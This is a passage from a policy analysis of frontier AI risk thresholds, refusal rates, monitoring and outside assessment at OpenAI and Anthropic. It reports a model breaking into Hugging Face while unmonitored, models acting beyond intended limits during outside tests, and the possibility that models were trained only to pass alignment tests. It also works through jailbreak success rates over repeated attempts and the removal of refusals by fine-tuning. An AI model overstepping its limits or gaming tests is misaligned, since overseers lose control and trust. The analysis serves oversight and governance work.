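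These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate, but weaker reasons to leave out the tolerance, because a company can decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing exactly how much there is. It could set a limit of one in 10,000 a year and admit that it cannot yet show it meets it. Outsiders would then know how large the gap was.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows why numerical probabilities matter. It argues that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases meant 5% and 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm could be as high as 2%, but if they meant 1% and 80%, it would be at most 0.2%. A company with a 1% tolerance would have to reject the first result and could accept the second.

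### Hazards with weak indicators or none

Company thresholds focus on sudden catastrophes and leave out harms that build up from many small events. Discrimination is one such harm, and it is partly measurable. Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of qualified men and 47% of equally qualified women. Among a million such women, 30,000 lose a recommendation, yet no single decision comes close to the deaths or losses that OpenAI's framework and SB 53 use to define catastrophe. NIST's generative AI profile covers biased output, but each organisation sets its own limit.

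Economic disruption is harder to turn into an indicator, because a test of how many office tasks a model can do does not show whether workers will lose their jobs, change what they do or earn more. The effect also depends on every other model on the market, so one developer's threshold would do little to limit it. Leaving such harms out of release thresholds makes sense, provided that governments measure them some other way. Dangers that nobody has listed are a larger worry, and most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for them.

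Testing abilities separately can also miss their combined effect. In a hypothetical example, an intruder has to trick an employee and then avoid detection, and each step works 10% of the time. A model that doubles both rates raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 4%. If the developer's threshold is a tripling of either rate, neither test reaches it, even though the attack is four times as likely to succeed.

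Combining general models with specialised tools creates a similar problem. Twenty general models and 50 biological tools make 1,000 possible pairs, so testers would have to choose the few that best fit a realistic route to harm.

The refusal rate is almost useless as a control indicator for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. Developers can instead fine-tune the model as an attacker would and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. In response to one recommendation, OpenAI trained the model on laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted, to prepare it for questions like those in ProtocolQA. METR also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA itself, because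 an earlier version had overestimated performance.

This is a much better test than measuring the model with its safeguards in place. But it covers only the fine-tuning methods the developer tried before release, and someone may find a more effective method a year later.

### What a refusal rate leaves unsaid

Refusals matter for a model that stays on its developer's servers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. The difference is smaller for an attacker who can keep trying, as this table shows for independent attempts.

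| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one success, Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 93% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, since many of Astra's failures may come from one technique that an attacker either knows or doesn't. Attackers will also invent techniques that OpenAI's tests don't cover.

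Besides relying on Astra's refusals, OpenAI runs filters, looks for misuse across conversations and acts against suspicious accounts. If the filters independently stopped 90% of the requests that Astra fails to refuse, only 0.85% of attempts would get through, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have a 35% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt also carried a 20% chance of losing the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing it would be about 4%. With ten accounts, that chance would rise to about 34%. Under these invented assumptions, stopping people from opening new accounts would reduce the risk more than raising the refusal rate by a few points.

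These figures don't measure residual risk. One successful jailbreak may produce a single useful answer, while a serious attack could require hundreds, and the number of people trying matters as much as their success rate. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its framework sets no maximum for that risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of the policy's safeguard sections, which generally specify no level of assurance. Without such a level, there is no basis for judging whether 91.5% is good enough.

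Interpreting a model's refusal rate on harmful requests also requires its refusal rate on harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including defensive cybersecurity work.

Other safeguards monitor what the model does on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. A pause within an hour would be soon enough to interrupt an attack like AISI's fastest run on the Zero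 Energy network, which took more than five hours, but a short theft of data could be over by then. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. A full control indicator would also include the share of dangerous actions that the detectors miss.

Even a good monitor protects only the systems it covers. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

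### What OpenAI did when Astra crossed its threshold

Astra is the best test so far of whether reaching a company's highest threshold changes what the company does.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
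| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |

OpenAI then released the model, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

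The threshold was only part of the reason for the two-week pause, which followed a real break-in that did not involve Astra. The decision of 7 August had its own effects, including monitoring of all Astra's work with tools and a halt to activities that fell short of the new controls. On 18 August, a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to meet the new security standard. These measures took up OpenAI's time and computing power, so the threshold did influence what the company did.

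Only 25 days passed between the first warning and the judgement that Astra was safe enough to release. Version 2 of the framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model but did not specify them, so OpenAI had to write the requirements, meet them and judge the result in the same few weeks. Because OpenAI had not set these requirements before it had a model to sell, outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the decision with. The threshold worked well as a warning but did little to limit what OpenAI could decide afterwards.

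OpenAI's promised revision of its Preparedness Framework had still not appeared by early November. The company's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how OpenAI uses alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring from training to release. The delay also affects OpenAI's legal paperwork, because the separate Frontier Governance Framework it published in May for its duties in California and Europe applies parts of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

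It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has a team doing this work. The Financial Times reported the disbandment of the company's preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic changed its commitments before any threshold forced it to stop. Originally, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and turned some of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

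Anthropic argues mainly that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, less careful ones take the lead and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that ambiguous test results make a weak case for asking others to stop, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also doubts that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

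Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the change for GovAI, at first reacted badly to it. They think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Pausing would send a costly signal that the danger was real, whereas publishing a report that admitted to unacceptable risk and releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports. They argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

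Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Keeping the promise and using that exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its model added. They conclude that admitting the constraint is better than keeping a commitment that nobody will follow.

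That is a good reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause for as long as necessary, but a weaker reason to leave out less demanding commitments, such as the minimum safety staffing or board approval that Williams and Freund suggest. OpenAI's experience in August indicates that a leading company can withstand slowing down for a few weeks, though it is little guide to the effects of a year-long pause.

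### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now relies on its Risk Reports to partly replace the old promise, so it matters how well they hold up under outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

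They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

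Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, so reaching the same conclusion next time will require better evidence. Readers of the public report also could not have reached the finding on monitoring themselves.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under version 3.0 of the policy, even reaching the full automated research threshold would mainly have committed Anthropic to pursue goals from its safety roadmap, which it does not treat as hard commitments. Disputes over whether a model has crossed these thresholds therefore matter less, because the answer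 changes little about what Anthropic must do.

### A common hazard scale

Governments could replace the companies' separate thresholds with a single scale, much as health authorities sort pathogens into risk groups that help determine laboratory precautions. The same cyber skills can now be rated Critical at one company and cross no threshold at another. A common scale with binding duties would answer Anthropic's main objection to acting alone, because its rivals would have to take the same precautions. It would also let public bodies choose the risk tolerance, as Campos and colleagues recommend.

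Anthropic's former scale of AI Safety Levels shows how difficult it can be to specify safeguards in advance. Anthropic hoped the scale might become an industry standard, but it defined only the early levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank. It has since stopped specifying safeguards so far ahead because it considers that too rigid. A similar scale would be harder to correct if it were written into law.

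For some dangers, there may be too little science to support a scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have simply trained their models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety claims.

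A government could begin with cyber and biological dangers, set in law the level of risk it will tolerate, and let a technical body update the tests. A common scale would not make ambiguous results clearer, but the government could use it to require every developer to treat a model as dangerous when the evidence is inconclusive. Companies now do this voluntarily and on their own terms.

### Required tests before release

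The EU Code expects independent testing in most cases, but the United States has no equivalent federal requirement. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compared the draft with the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, and found it stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law because it would override so much state law. The Next Web reported that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers can often say only that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, so the government would rarely have such proof before release.

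Secrecy is an easier problem to solve. Developers don't want to hand over their models, and testers don't want to reveal their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes secure computing methods that hide the questions from the developer. In one biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. The paper also describes a framework with four levels of audit assurance from AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in January 2026. If a law specified which level it required, a quick outside check could not count as a thorough one.

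Tests tied to a release can come too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before the public had access to the models involved. Outside testing also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits. Any law requiring outside tests would need to set security standards for the testers.

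METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of single releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information on how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This approach suits dangers from AI use inside a company better than a test before release does. However, the companies took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR could publish.

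### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors go further by working within the company and seeing how it uses its models day to day. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The recommended minimum scope is the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents and the models' alignment.

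Anthropic's programme comes closer to this. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team in October 2026. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the pilot the company announced in November is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control.

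In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

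The missing access matters because some of the most important failures have been organisational. A test of Astra's abilities could not have revealed that OpenAI had left another model unmonitored, but a message from an employee might have. Assessors who see only what a company agrees to show them may still find errors in its tests, but they are less likely to learn which tests it never ran. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should be able to tell what it could not check.
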